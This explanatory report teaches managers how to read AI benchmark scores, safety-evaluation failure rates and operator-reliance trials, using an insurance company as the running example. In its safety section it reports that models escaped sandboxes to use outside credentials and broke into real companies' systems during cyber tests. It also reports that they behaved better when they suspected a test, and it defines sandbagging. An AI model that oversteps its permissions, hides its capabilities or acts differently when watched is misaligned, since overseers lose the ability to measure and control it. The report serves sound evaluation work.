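Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or the same question in ten languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For one reading test, Miller calculated that the correct standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave, which made the test about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions.

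If the company's 500 questions were about 100 claims, with five questions on each, the margin of error for the 83% would be between 3 and 7 points. It would be 3 points if the five answers on each claim were unrelated, and 7 points if they were always all right or all wrong.

#### What publishers report

Some leaderboards include this uncertainty. Scale AI (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, reported the top score on a very difficult test as 18.81 ± 1.47. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a set of 2,500 questions, for which the simple formula gives a margin of about 1.5. On the leaderboard, four models with scores from 7.22 to 9.15 shared second place. The ranks fit the rule that a model's rank is one more than the number of models whose whole range lies above its own.

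*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

### Right once or right every time?

A model that has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent try will succeed at least once in four tries 94% of the time, and in all four tries 6% of the time. A developer can therefore publish 50%, 94% or 6% for the same model. The 94% is relevant if someone can easily recognise a good answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works. An operator who receives one answer about coverage and can't easily check it needs to know the 50%. An operator who relies on the system all day also needs to know the 6%, which measures how consistently it succeeds.

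*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four similar questions, and a model passes a family only if it solves all four across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of only 86% of families.

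Some fall was inevitable because every family requires many right answers. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would answer four variants correctly twice each only 78% of the time (0.97⁸), and four times each only 61% of the time. The actual average of 86% is higher than both, so the mistakes seem to be concentrated in certain families. That helps operators, who can learn to recognise a recurring weakness. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. An insurer whose system assesses photographs of water damage should test its visual perception separately.

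The best model passed 92.4% of question families, so it failed about one in thirteen. A single mistake can be enough to fail a family, and on single tries the best models missed only 2% to 4% of questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) mistakenly concludes that the model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. With 136 families, the 92.4% also has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so small differences near the top of the ranking may be due to chance.

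That model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which also had the 59% hallucination rate. The two results are compatible because one test measures consistency on easy questions and the other measures what a model does when it lacks a fact. A buyer who saw only one result could form a very favourable or very unfavourable impression, depending on which.

Strict scoring can also make a model look worse than a reader might expect. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of work with long professional documents. A task counts only if the answer meets every criterion, and there are about 13 criteria per document (1,275 for 100 documents). If each task had 13 criteria and failures were independent, a model that met 92% of the criteria would pass about a third of the tasks (0.92¹³ = 0.34). Whether the 33% or the 92% matters more depends on whether a report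 with one mistake is still useful.

### Does the test resemble the job?

The insurance company's current model scores 79% on the benchmark, yet 96% of its rechecked coverage answers were right. The benchmark score is lower because the benchmark questions are harder than most claims. A benchmark score does not predict how accurate a model will be at work, and it may not even predict which model will do better there.

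Benchmark designers often choose questions because models fail them. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results therefore don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Humanity's Last Exam used a stricter rule, rejecting any question that leading AI models could already answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026), so low early scores were partly a result of the selection.

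Designers also change their tests. When Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. The firm's general Intelligence Index combined ten tests in 2025 and now combines nine, most of them different. Anyone who plots scores over time needs to check that they come from the same version of the test.

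#### Recalculate the score for the job

If a developer publishes separate scores for each type of question, a company can weight them by how often each type comes up in its own work. For example, if 400 of the 500 benchmark questions involve only text and 100 involve photographs, but half of the company's claims depend on photographs, the company can give the two scores equal weight.

| | Newer model | Current model |
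|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 88% | 80% |
| Photograph questions | 63% | 75% |
| Benchmark (80% text, 20% photographs) | 83% | 79% |
| Company's claims (50% text, 50% photographs) | 75.5% | 77.5% |

The newer model scores higher on the benchmark but would probably do slightly worse on the company's mix of claims. The older model's 2-point lead on that mix depends heavily on 100 photograph questions and could easily be due to chance, so the company has reason to run its own test before rejecting the newer model. It could test both models on several hundred past claims with known outcomes and compare their answers claim by claim.

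#### Tests built from real work

Some benchmarks use tasks that people have delegated or paid for. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

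GPT-6 Astra did much better on ShellBench, which Faisal (2026) describes in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*. It completed 62.5% of the 100 tasks, which include reconciling expenses and replying to long email threads. The model has therefore scored about 21%, 33% and 62.5% on three tests that resemble office work. The tests differ in task length, scoring strictness and the software around the model, so none of these scores is the share of office work the model can do.

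ShellBench's result also shows why the number of tasks matters. ShellBench graded 53,100 runs of 12 models, an average of 4,425 per model, but used only 100 tasks. If the runs were independent, the margin for the 62.5% would be 1.4 points. If the model always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others, the margin for new tasks of the same kind would be about 9.5 points. The true margin lies between these figures, and the company's claims may not be the same kind of task.

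#### Does the name fit?

A test has "construct validity" if it measures the ability that its name suggests. Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks are presented as tests of abstract abilities, such as reasoning, whose definitions are vague or disputed. Professional exams raise a similar problem. According to the University of Sydney's commentary, passing a bar exam is a fair sign that a person can practise law, but not that an AI system can. A person who can recall and apply that much law has usually acquired other skills too, such as noticing that a client has left something out, but a model can have the knowledge without those skills.

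### How people read stated accuracy

Few experiments have tested how people interpret a model's overall accuracy, and most of them involve members of the public making decisions with one model. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Participants trusted the model more when the researchers stated a higher accuracy. Their trust also depended on the accuracy they observed, which changed how much the stated accuracy mattered.

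As with the tally of 40 past claims, a few observed answers are weak evidence against an accuracy score measured on several thousand questions. They should count for more if they come from the work the system will be used for and the test questions did not.

Operators often see both a model's overall accuracy and its confidence in each answer. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showed participants both. The confidence scores affected how accurate participants thought the model was, but the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed generally had more influence on whether they followed its predictions.

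Explaining the percentage may not be enough. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) told people the accuracy of a system that predicted loan outcomes and explained the figure with analogies from familiar fields. The analogies did not help people rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own ability at the task. A manager who compares a model's 83% with a guess that the staff would score 95% would make the same mistake. The manager could avoid it by having the staff take the test too.

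People also draw conclusions about abilities that nobody has tested. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people who had seen a model answer one question changed their expectations for another. People generalised in consistent ways, probably much as they would about a person, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to use them for, because their successes had led people to trust them too widely. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that general-purpose models can seem competent at everything, which hides their weaknesses in particular fields.

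No published experiment seems to have tested whether officials or managers can interpret a table of benchmark scores, or whether a course makes them better at it. This is a serious gap, because they decide which model thousands of other people will use. The health research on matching denominators and on positive and negative wording applies to officials and managers only by analogy, because those experiments mostly involved patients reading about one or two risks, while a benchmark table may compare 18 models on nine tests.

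The case for teaching people to use counts is somewhat stronger, because converting a hallucination rate into numbers of right, wrong and withheld answers takes the same kind of calculation as working out what a warning means. A teacher could give managers the 60% accuracy and the 59% hallucination rate and ask them to complete "__ of __ answers given are wrong" for a test of 1,000 questions. The correct answer is "236 of 836". Someone who writes "590 of 1,000" has applied the hallucination rate to all the questions. Another manager might write "236 of 1,000", which counts the wrong answers correctly but includes the questions that the model declined to answer.

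## How to read the results of a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation measures how often a model does something it shouldn't, or tests whether it can do something dangerous. In the one-page evaluation on the insurance operator's desk, the newer model took a forbidden action in 3 of 500 staged cases, or 0.6%. Before managers let the model work unsupervised, they need to know how many failures that rate would mean in a year of use, how many they can accept, and how closely the staged cases resemble real ones.

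### When testers find no failures

Suppose testers run 300 cases and see no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If a model fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 cases without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with failure rates up to about 1%.

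Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it.

A rate that sounds small can mean many failures once a model is in heavy use.

| Tests without a failure | True rate could be up to | Failures in 100,000 runs a year | Failures in a million runs a day |
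|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 a year | 10,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 a year | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 a year | 10 a day |

If testers see one, two or three failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8. For 3 failures in 500 cases, the limit is 7.8 ÷ 500, or about 1.6%. The interval given earlier for this result ends at 1.7% because it splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends.

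The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch only a share d of failures, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). For example, if a monitor misses half of all failures, 300 clean cases are compatible with a true failure rate of 2%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used an automatic monitor to look for models cheating in its tests. Its staff checked the monitor against examples of cheating they had identified by hand, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still describes the resulting rates as lower bounds.

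A search can also miss whole groups of cases. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The tiny failure rate obtained by dividing 4 by 481 million would mean little, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

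### Set the limit before reading the result

A failure rate can support a decision only if someone has said what rate is acceptable. When a company can estimate how much money it loses per failure, the earlier rule for precautions gives a break-even failure rate, which is the money saved per run divided by the loss per failure.

Suppose unsupervised use saves the insurance company €8 per session, and a forbidden action costs €5,000 on average. The break-even rate is 0.16%. At the measured rate of 0.6%, the company would save €800,000 over 100,000 sessions but lose €3 million through 600 forbidden actions. The interval of 0.1% to 1.7% just includes the break-even rate, so unsupervised use might save money overall, but it probably wouldn't. If delaying all outgoing messages cut the average loss to €400, the break-even rate would be 2%, above the whole interval.

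Some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, have no sensible price. Developers set thresholds for these, but readers can't always tell where a threshold lies. In Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, expert teams wrote biological research plans with the model's help, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but asked what number would have counted as crossing it. A developer that doesn't fix this number in advance can explain away each small increase.

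A limit also needs a test that a good enough model can pass. If a company requires no failures in 300 cases to show that a model's failure rate is below 1%, a model with a true rate of 0.5% will pass only 22% of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 775 cases is equally strict about the 1% limit, but the same model would pass 46% of the time. Failing either test therefore doesn't show that a model's true rate is above 1%.

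### Compare two models

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic tests what its models do when a sandbox has a hole in it. In one test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports. If each model faced 1,800 independent scenarios once, the results would look like this:

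| Model | Used outside material | Scenarios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | about 56 | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | about 59 | 2.6% to 4.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | about 92 | 4.2% to 6.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | about 702 | 37% to 41% |

Mythos 5 clearly behaved worse than the other three, and Sonnet 5.5 probably did worse than Mythos 5.2. The test doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5, because Opus 5.5 failed in only about four more scenarios. Even if the two models differed on only those four scenarios, all four failures would fall on the same model one time in eight if the models were equally safe. Testers would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 points, assuming the two models' results were unrelated.

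A developer can tell readers when a difference is too small to matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error".

Related scenarios widen the intervals, as related questions do in a benchmark. Siren, another Anthropic test, has more than 1,700 scenarios but only 26 sandboxes. For a failure rate of 25%, the margin of error would be 2 percentage points if the scenarios were independent, and 17 if a model always behaved the same way in the same sandbox.

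### Check what counts as a failure

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which a model receives a routine task in a weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation.

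The choice between these definitions greatly changes the result. The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6%. A critic could publish the first range and the developer the second, and both would be accurate.

Which range a company needs depends on what it wants to prevent. If an agent at the insurance company opens a folder of medical records without permission, the company may have broken privacy law even if the agent never uses the records. For that risk, the 21% to 32% range is more relevant. A company worried only about stolen passwords might reasonably use the lower range.

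### Doubts that no interval covers

Confidence intervals account only for chance, and differences between tests and real use can matter much more.

#### Scenarios designed to provoke failure

Testers usually choose scenarios in which failure is likely, because ordinary sessions would rarely produce failures. This makes the measured rate higher than the rate in daily use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the insurance company's sessions contains a temptation like those in Siren, and the model misuses what it finds in 1.6% of these. With 100,000 sessions a year, the company would see between one and two cases a year (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.016). Someone who applied the 1.6% to all sessions would expect 1,600.

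The weak point in this calculation is the 1 in 1,000, which, like a base rate, the company may have to guess. Tempting scenarios also reveal only failures that testers thought of, so a low rate in Siren is no evidence about other failures, such as false statements to customers.

#### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Two other published figures are much lower, partly because they measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model privately considered the possibility in 29% of transcripts.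 *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2.

None of these percentages shows how much the models' behaviour changed. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by another blogger, peralice (2026), describes a small experiment that suggests the change can be large. Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. When the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same statement made little difference (57% and 53%).

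peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. But if suspicion reduced failures by the same factor in the insurance company's test, the rate without suspicion would be 0.6% × 34 ÷ 7, or 2.9%, well above the 1.7% at which the confidence interval ends. Doubts about test awareness can therefore matter more than doubts about sample size.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model more reckless. This probably happened in the four incidents at real companies, where the Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

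Testers can add a sentence about testing to a random half of the cases, as in peralice's experiment, and compare the failure rates of the two halves. This is better than comparing cases in which the model wrote that it suspected a test with cases in which it didn't, because a model may suspect a test without writing so, and the cases that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. Even with a random split, the model may suspect a test in many of the cases without the added sentence.

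#### Abilities that the test did not bring out

A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability may still have that ability. If it fails to complete a cyberattack, for example, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or unclear instructions. It may also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". A success does show that the model can do at least that much.

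The opposite problem arises when a model solves too many of the tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It couldn't find one, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the 38 tasks alone could not support that conclusion, and METR also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic.

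#### A different setting after release

Failure rates depend on the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 35%). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The result is serious evidence about what the model may do under those conditions, but an insurer can't use it to predict how often the model would overstep when handling claims.

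Instructions alone can greatly change the rate. In Siren, describing the sandbox and adding six explicit rules made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Removing text that gave a model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of six models. Deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure had much less effect. A company that writes "do whatever it takes to settle the claim" into its agent's instructions could therefore make the agent less safe than the developer measured, so it should test the model with its own instructions.

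When Anthropic combined clear rules with a reporting tool and an automatic check on the agent's actions, misuse of outside material fell to zero in five of the six models. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 1,700 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% in that set-up.

### State the quality of the evidence separately

Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty about a number from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. A confidence interval expresses only direct uncertainty, so three failures in 500 cases give the same interval no matter how closely the cases resemble real claims.

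If an evaluator widened the interval to allow for poor evidence, readers would not know what the problem was or how to fix it. Running 5,000 more cases, for example, would greatly narrow an interval that only accounts for chance, but it would not help if the model recognised all of them as tests.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a confidence scale alongside likelihood terms such as "very likely". The scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. Safety evaluators could likewise write that a failure rate is likely below 2%, but that they have low confidence in this estimate because the test cases were artificial. They would need to explain both terms, since "likely" and "low confidence" are easy to confuse.

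Some evaluators may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Numerical ranges lowered trust only slightly, while statements of uncertainty in words tended to lower it more. This is a good reason to print the interval, but the experiments did not test statements about evidence quality.

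In 2021, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues tested how people respond to statements about the quality of evidence, in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*. They showed Americans a graphic about eye protection against the virus. People told that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less and thought the protection less effective. Those told nothing about quality responded much like those told it was high. If managers react the same way, an evaluation that leaves out its weaknesses will seem stronger than it is. The drop in trust after a "low quality" label is appropriate, because people should rely less on weak evidence.

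#### Questions that more data can't settle

In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that some professional uncertainties can't be expressed as percentages. A doctor can reasonably put a 70% probability on a bacterial infection. But when a patient keeps returning with vague complaints that might indicate abuse at home, the doctor also has to decide what to ask and what to record, and competent colleagues may disagree even when they have the same facts. Delacroix and colleagues fear that a system which presents only probabilities will distract from such questions. They want professional groups to decide together how AI systems should express these uncertainties.

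Safety evaluations contain questions of this kind, though the paper offers an argument without an experiment and a manager must still either release a model or hold it back. In Siren, someone has to judge whether any reasonable reading of the task allowed an action. If five reviewers examine the insurance company's three forbidden actions and two think one was permitted, the report can include both views. Averaging them into "2.6 forbidden actions" would hide a disagreement about the rules, which the company could settle by writing clearer ones.

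#### Risk reports in 2026

METR's summary of its work on Mythos 5.2 separates several of these elements. METR (2026) describes the model as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, then names the main evidence, including one task and information from Anthropic. It introduces another conclusion with "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely". In a separate note on independence, METR says that it received no payment and wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it, so readers can decide how much that matters.

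Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states most of its main claims in graded words, either for a likelihood ("unlikely") or for the size of a risk or expected harm ("low"). It rates severe, unnoticed misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", but it rates the four claims supporting this conclusion less strongly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A separate section lists limitations, including that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

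Several moderate pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any of them would alone, but not if they share a weakness. One of the four claims relies on the alignment assessment and another on experience with earlier models. If models behave better when they suspect a test, both claims could be wrong for the same reason. Readers should ask which single mistake would undermine the most claims.

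Nobody seems to have tested how well managers or officials read safety evaluations, or whether a separate statement of evidence quality improves their decisions. The case for including such a statement rests on logic and on studies of the general public.

### A poor summary and a better one

Suppose the insurance company's managers receive this summary of the 500 staged cases:

> The new model passed its safety evaluation. It behaved safely in 99.4% of tests and is more than twice as safe as the current model. It leaked no customer data. Overall risk is low, and the model is ready for unsupervised use.

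Every number in it is correct, but the managers could easily make a bad decision. A better version would be:

> Testers ran the new model through 500 staged cases designed to tempt it, and it took a forbidden action in 3. At that rate, our 100,000 sessions a year would include about 600 forbidden actions, though the result is also consistent with anywhere from 100 to 1,700. Our limit is 160. The current model failed in 7 of the same cases, but the difference is too small to show which model is safer. The new model leaked no customer data in the 200 cases where it had access to any, but the true rate there could be up to 1.5%. The quality of this evidence is low. The real rate of forbidden actions may be lower because the cases were more tempting than daily work. It may also be higher because the model wrote in 180 cases that it might be in a test, and no case lasted more than 20 minutes,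 while real sessions can last hours. We recommend requiring a person's approval for every outgoing message and reconsidering after 3,000 closely checked sessions.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Passed" becomes a count and a limit | Managers can see that the estimate of 600 is far above the 160 at which unsupervised use stops paying. |
| 99.4% becomes 3 and 497 | Giving both counts avoids a flattering frame, and "500 staged cases" supplies the reference class. |
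| The rate becomes failures per year | A rate of 0.6% sounds negligible, but 600 forbidden actions do not. |
| "Twice as safe" disappears | Even if the models failed in entirely different cases, a split of 7 to 3 would be common between equally safe models. |
| "No leaks" gets an upper limit | Only 200 cases gave the model a chance to leak data, and 3 ÷ 200 is 1.5%. |
| "Low risk" becomes a statement about the evidence | The managers learn why the real rate could differ from the measured one, and in which direction. |
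| The recommendation includes a condition | By the rule of three, 3,000 sessions without a forbidden action would put the rate below 0.1%, under the company's limit of 0.16%. |

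## How to test whether the training worked

After a course on warnings and confidence scores, the insurance company could quiz its operators on how likely it is that a flagged agent misbehaved if 90 of 2,088 flags are right. A good result would show that operators can work this out when asked, but not that they think of it at work or decide more claims correctly. In the city photograph experiment described earlier, most participants learned that the AI's scores were off, but their decisions hardly improved.

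### Four outcomes

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the number | Ask what a score means, or have operators calculate a predictive value | Whether they use this when they decide |
| Telling right advice from wrong | Compare how often they accept each | Whether they make more right decisions overall |
| Quality of final decisions | Count right decisions, or add up the cost of wrong ones | Why the decisions got better or worse |
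| Retention | Repeat the other measurements weeks later | Whether the skill survives a change of model |

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI system, which doesn't measure whether they accept its right advice and reject its wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) searched for experiments that did measure this, and 22 of the 729 search results qualified. The changes these experiments tested, such as added explanations, improved reliance in 7 studies, made it worse in 5 and had no clear effect in 6, so a company can't assume that a sensible-looking course will help.

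Acceptance is also hard to measure. If an operator already thinks a claim is covered and the AI agrees, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore often have people answer alone first, then count only the cases in which the AI disagrees. Bo and colleagues did this, and warn that showing the advice straight away can artificially inflate over-reliance because people are less engaged with the question. But operators usually see the AI's answer straight away at work. The company could present most test cases as they appear at work, and in the rest ask for the operator's answer before showing the AI's.

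For final decisions, it helps to know how much people could improve. In the same experiment, people answered 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46% with the model's advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have reached 62%, so better reliance could have added at most 16 points.

### A course that seems to succeed

Suppose the company's AI system recommends paying or refusing difficult claims, and 80% of its recommendations are right. Because there are only two options, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. The company tests its operators before and after a course that warns them about the system's mistakes.

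| Of 100 claims | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 | 11 |
| Right decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 60 + 11 = 71 |

After the course, the share of right decisions fell from 80% to 71%, and operators would now do better if they accepted every recommendation without reading it. The course prevented 3 wrong acceptances, so a manager could truthfully report that over-reliance fell by a quarter, but it also caused 12 wrong rejections. The course would be worth having only if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

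Some published measures would not detect the problem. Bo and colleagues' ratio of the two acceptance rates would rise from 1.5 (90 ÷ 60) to 1.67 (75 ÷ 45), which looks like progress even though the difference between the rates stays at 30 points. The ratio rises only because the same 15-point drop is a larger share of 60% than of 90%.

The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong in the test cases. Bo and colleagues made half of the advice on their logic questions wrong, as did the Estonian study of ChatGPT's puzzle solutions. On a test like that, the company's operators would get 65% of decisions right both before and after the course, so the harm would not show up.

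### More cautious or more discerning?

Signal detection theory distinguishes between two reasons why people might accept fewer wrong recommendations, which are that they are more cautious or that they are better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and that the operator accepts everything above some cut-off. Right recommendations tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. A more cautious operator has a higher cut-off and accepts fewer recommendations of both kinds. Only a more discerning operator, for whom the two groups overlap less, can accept fewer wrong recommendations without also rejecting more right ones.

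Researchers calculate discernment (d′, pronounced "d-prime") and caution (c) from the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means someone can't tell right advice from wrong, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting advice.

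| | z for right advice | z for wrong advice | Discernment, d′ | Caution, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After the course | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.80 | −0.27 |

The operators became more cautious but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Their d′ fell somewhat, though that result assumes that their impressions of right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of equal width. If d′ had stayed at 1.03, operators who accepted 45% of wrong recommendations would still have accepted 82% of right ones, and 76% of their decisions would have been right. Added caution therefore accounts for about 4 of the 9 percentage points of accuracy they lost, and the lower d′ for the other 5.

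Changing only how cautious these operators are would not help them much. With a d′ of 1.03, they would make the right decision about 82% of the time at the best possible cut-off, which is less cautious than the one they used before the course. To do much better, they need to improve at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, for example by learning which kinds of claim the system gets wrong.

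Other groups may be too reluctant to take the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they were also too cautious, since the AI was right in 77% of all cases. A course of warnings would probably have made their decisions worse. A company should measure both d′ and c before it decides what to teach.

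The formulas can fail when each person sees only a few cases. An operator who accepts none of 8 wrong recommendations has a rate of 0%, for which z is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of cases. The rate then becomes 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 6%.

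### How to run a trial

A before-and-after comparison can't show what the course itself did, because operators may improve with practice or get harder claims the second time. Suppose the company has 80 operators who handle difficult claims. It could proceed as follows:

1. All 80 judge 40 past claims with known outcomes. The AI's recommendation is wrong on 8 of them, which matches its real error rate on difficult claims.
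2. The company draws lots. Half the operators take the course, while the others carry on with their normal work.
3. A week later, everyone judges 40 new claims.
4. Eight weeks after the course, everyone judges another 40 new claims, without a refresher. Only then do the remaining operators take the course.

Drawing lots prevents the keenest operators from all ending up in the trained group. The untrained group shows how much people improve just by taking the tests, which was 11 points in the trial of the double tree. New claims prevent operators from answering from memory. The company should vary which set of claims operators get first, in case one set is easier.

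The test should also resemble the job. Operators should use their normal screens and have only as much time per claim as on a busy day, since someone who can fill in a double tree in five quiet minutes may not manage it with 30 claims waiting. The participants should be the people who will do the work, because experienced operators know the policies better than online volunteers do but may also have firmer habits. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

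Eighty operators, split into two groups of forty, are barely enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 45%, each group would need about 170 decisions on wrong recommendations if the decisions were independent. But a trusting operator tends to accept one wrong recommendation after another. If each operator sees 8 wrong recommendations and decisions by the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 290 decisions, and forty operators provide 320. A smaller company could give each operator more claims or run the trial jointly with other companies.

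### Rare failures and planted cases

The trial works because one in five recommendations on difficult claims is wrong. Across all coverage answers, the system's error rate is 4%, so the company would need over 4,000 answers per group to collect 170 errors. If agents misbehave in 1 of 1,000 sessions, the company would need 170,000 sessions per group, but it runs only 100,000 a year. At that rate of misconduct, an operator who reviews 200 sessions has an 18% chance of seeing any.

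Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when failures are rare. If one session in 1,000 is bad, an operator who approves every session without looking is right 99.9% of the time. The company has to measure separately how many bad sessions operators catch and how many harmless ones they stop.

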